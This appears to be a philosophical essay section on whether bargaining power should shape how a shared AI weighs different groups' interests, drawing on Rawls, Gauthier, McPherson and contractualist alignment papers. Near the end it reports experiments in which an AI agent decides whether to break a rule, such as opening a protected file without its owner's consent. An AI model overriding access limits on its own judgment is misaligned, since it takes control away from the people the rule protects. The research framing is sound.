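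### Rawls on threat advantage

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, rejected deriving fairness from the parties' bargaining positions. In Braithwaite's case, one musician gets more playing time because he minds noise less. Rawls imagines replacing him with a drummer who doesn't care whether his neighbour plays the violin, and who by the same reasoning could play as often as he liked. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness".

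He later compared this principle to trial by combat, which also settles disputes. People adopt principles of justice partly to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, and a principle that gives the most to whoever is best at them defeats that purpose.

In the 1958 paper, Rawls instead has people agree in advance on how to judge complaints about their shared institutions. They must keep to the same principles later, in circumstances they can't foresee, so each person should choose as if an enemy were going to assign their place. A state that now controls the supply of chips might hesitate to base everyone's weight on the power to obstruct, because in twenty years it might depend on another country's robots.

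This works less well if a party expects always to be the most powerful. Rawls assumed that people were equal enough in power that nobody could dominate the rest, and a superintelligence might make that false. His later veil of ignorance avoids this problem only if Builder already has a moral reason to ignore its own strength.

Otsuka cites a later passage in which Rawls says a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls's reason is that accidents of history shouldn't affect the principles that will govern a society from now on. This reason seems to apply even more strongly to the goals of a long-lasting AI than to an ordinary contract, since people who weren't born when the parties negotiated may have to live with the result.

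Rawls measures mutual advantage from an equal division, so with a fixed total the running example would stay at 1–9–90, because nobody could gain without someone else losing. If paying Builder more increased the total, many unequal divisions could benefit everyone. Otsuka points out that mutual advantage wouldn't then be enough to choose among them, even though it is measured from equality.

### Two traditions, and the burden of proof

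Brian Barry, who had criticized Braithwaite's approach, later distinguished two traditions of thought about justice. In the mutual advantage tradition, just terms are those that self-interested people would accept given their bargaining power, and people keep to them because doing so benefits them. In the impartiality tradition, just terms are those that people could reasonably accept if nobody used a bargaining advantage, and people keep to them because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others.

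The mutual advantage tradition explains why Builder would take part, but it can leave Bystanders with nothing. Impartiality can protect them, but it doesn't guarantee that Builder will be better off by being just.

Defenders of mutual advantage can reasonably ask for an argument against threat advantage, since Rawls's remark seems obvious but is hard to explain. Bargaining power affects many arrangements that the law permits and most people tolerate, such as wages that a union wins by threatening to strike. And if morality is supposed to benefit everyone, it must leave powerful people at least as well off as they would be without it, which may require giving them more than others. Anyone who thinks that morality benefits everyone and must also cancel all differences in power therefore needs to explain how both can be true.

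This is a good argument against holding both views. Builder can't benefit from getting 1 unit if it could innocently get 40 alone. But people in the impartial tradition don't have to say that justice benefits everyone. Abolishing slavery made some slaveholders poorer, and few people now think this made abolition less just.

One can also require that everyone benefit while cancelling only some differences in power, as Gauthier does. Even if each party must receive at least its fallback, Bystanders could still be given nearly half of the total. Builder and Blocker could do better by leaving together, which gives them a reason to exclude Bystanders but not a right to do so. The requirement that everyone benefit therefore doesn't justify the 65–35 split.

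### Consent under pressure

Rawls and Gauthier both use hypothetical agreements. In *Rationality in Agreement*, Harman (2009) contrasts Rawls's view with his own, which bases morality on actual agreement. As McPherson describes Harman's theory, moral rules emerge as people with unequal power and wealth bargain. Poor people may have to settle for limited help from the rich. In response to the charge that this is unfair, Harman says that many people don't think a large difference in power is enough to invalidate an agreement.

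McPherson accepts that an agreement reflecting power can be just for some business contracts, but not for the moral rules that everyone has to live by. The goals of a shared AI are more like those rules. Someone who dislikes a contract can often look for another, but Bystanders may not be able to avoid the only superintelligence.

Gauthier suggests that an agreement should be voluntary, but nobody actually chooses anything in a hypothetical agreement, so he asks whether its terms are rationally acceptable. This test cannot distinguish a robbery from a fair exchange, because it is also rational to hand over your wallet to an armed robber. Only the baseline distinguishes them, so Gauthier's theory needs the proviso to assess the baseline.

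Sometimes people are under pressure that the other party didn't cause. McPherson describes a multinational company that has been looking for people desperate enough to work for barely more than they need to survive, and that wants to move its factories to a country devastated by a natural disaster. Its workers are better off than they would be if the company didn't exist, so it passes the test that makes this comparison, but many people would still call the arrangement exploitation.

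McPherson argues that the word "unfair" can't settle by itself whether an agreement that reflects power is just. The word means only that people aren't getting what they are due, so we first need a view about what they are due. The same applies to AI value aggregation. If one person calls equal weights fair and another calls weights based on contribution fair, they disagree about what people are due, and thinking harder about the word "fair" won't resolve that.

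Suppose Builder and Blocker offered Bystanders 1 unit in return for their political support. Bystanders would be right to accept if they would otherwise get nothing. Their acceptance would show that they preferred 1 unit to none, but it would not show whether they were due 20.

Consent is better evidence of fairness when people can refuse and still live decently. If Bystanders already had a guaranteed 20 units, they could turn down a bad offer, so their accepting an offer would be stronger evidence that it was fair. A guaranteed minimum would therefore do more good if people received it before the negotiations than if they had to bargain for it.

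Pressure also affects what people owe each other afterwards. In Rawls's 1958 account, people who knowingly accept the benefits of an arrangement they regard as fair have a duty to do their part. Bystanders who accepted 1 unit only because they had no choice wouldn't have that duty to Builder and Blocker, though they might have other reasons to comply, such as avoiding a war. Builder and Blocker would then have to depend more on monitoring and force.

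### A truce or a shared principle

A theory that Rawls traces back at least to the Greek Sophists treats justice as a pact between people of roughly equal power. Each would dominate the others if they could, but since they can't, they call a truce and agree on some rules. McPherson similarly says that when the weak accept an arrangement because of a credible threat of force, it is a mere modus vivendi, a way for people to live together without agreeing on what is right.

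A truce and a shared principle have different consequences when one side becomes weaker. If Builder found another supplier and no longer needed Blocker, a truce would give Builder no reason to keep providing 35 units, whereas if both had accepted the division on principle, Blocker would still be due the same amount. Rawls thinks people who can't justify their arrangements to each other by shared principles will see their relations as resting partly on force.

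If the alternative is a war over superintelligence, even a very unequal truce may save millions of lives, and it could give the parties time to find terms they all regard as fair. Rejecting every agreement that reflects power would be a mistake if it led to that war.

A truce is a poor basis for goals that an AI will keep indefinitely, because the truce's terms make sense only under a particular balance of power. Power-based terms are therefore easier to defend in a temporary agreement with a date for renegotiation, such as Intelsat's, than in permanent weights.

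### Contractualist work on AI alignment

Contractualists justify moral principles by asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply this idea to AI. They would prefer many AI systems to one powerful system that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. Each system would follow standards that the people concerned have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others.

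One of their reasons is political. They argue that building an impartially benevolent AI would go against the incentives of every developer that could realistically build one. They also think people are more likely to agree on some standards of behaviour than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two ideas of a fair agreement. On the less demanding one, which they associate with Gauthier, an agreement may be fair if everyone gains from a fair starting position and some further symmetry conditions hold. They favour a more demanding idea, which draws on Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, that the standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. If an AI exercises power over people, its standards must also be legitimate.

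A division of 65, 35 and 0 would have trouble meeting the more demanding standard, because Bystanders could reasonably object to getting nothing just because they couldn't obstruct the project. But Builder might reasonably object to a division of 1, 9 and 90 if it had borne most of the costs, so the standard doesn't necessarily require that division either. Applying the standard means judging which complaints are stronger, so McPherson's point about fairness applies here too.

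Contractualists can also accept some unequal influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto over an AI that copies their work, even if most users want it to. Developers who ask people to judge which outputs are harmful might give priority to those most exposed to the harm. In these examples, people get more say because they have a legitimate claim or are vulnerable, whereas a rule based on blocking power would usually give vulnerable people less say.

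The political argument is a problem for the more demanding idea of fairness. If self-interested developers won't build an AI that serves everyone impartially, they may also refuse standards that everyone could reasonably accept. Builder, for example, would have to give up some of its 65 units in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect well-designed norms and institutions to make cooperation worthwhile, but this works best for people whose cooperation the developers need.

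They also consider what to do if people can't agree. Where an AI has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own system. Where it could do serious harm, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. An AI could also follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Separate systems are a sensible answer for personal assistants, but they don't remove inequalities of power, because Builder's AI could be far more capable than anything Bystanders could afford.

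*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* comes closer to specifying a procedure. It requires an agreement to leave each person better off than their best outside option, and suggests the Nash product as one way to measure the benefit relative to a "non-cooperative baseline". This is in some tension with its ban on coercion, because if the baseline includes what parties could gain by endangering or threatening others, the formula will reward them for it. An AI would first need to correct the baseline with something like Gauthier's proviso.

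The next table combines this correction with the decision about who takes part, again on the assumption that the proviso removes 30 units from Builder's fallback.

| Who takes part | Fallbacks | Builder | Blocker | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and Blocker | 40, 10 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Builder and Blocker | 10, 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All three | 40, 10, 0 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| All three | 10, 10, 0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

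Including Bystanders and correcting Builder's fallback together reduce Builder's share from 65 units to under 37. But each member of Builder still gets over 120 times as much as a Bystander, because the last row gives each group equal weight regardless of population.

Under the paper's proposal, people can also bargain over how much weight each will give to the others' welfare. An AI could store these weights and reuse them when a new negotiation would take too much time or effort. The paper suggests equal weights as a reasonable default, though other weights might suit particular systems. Under this default, anyone who wants extra weight has to justify it. But if the parties bargained over the weights under pressure, an AI that reused them would carry the effects of that pressure into later decisions.

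The paper's experiments test whether language models can use this kind of reasoning. In one set of 240 cases, an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file when it can't reach the research collaborator who owns it. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person it protects. Models that simulated a negotiation almost always gave the answer the researchers considered correct, but they also produced the most text.

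The experimental results are encouraging for cases where everyone gains from the same action. Dividing 100 units is harder because a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another, and the experiments don't test whether a model can divide them fairly. A model can also be wrong about what an absent person would accept.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that, besides technical methods, a fair agreement needs democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI and ways for affected people to make their interests known. A model can simulate Bystanders' side of a negotiation, but Bystanders would need such institutions to reject an offer themselves.
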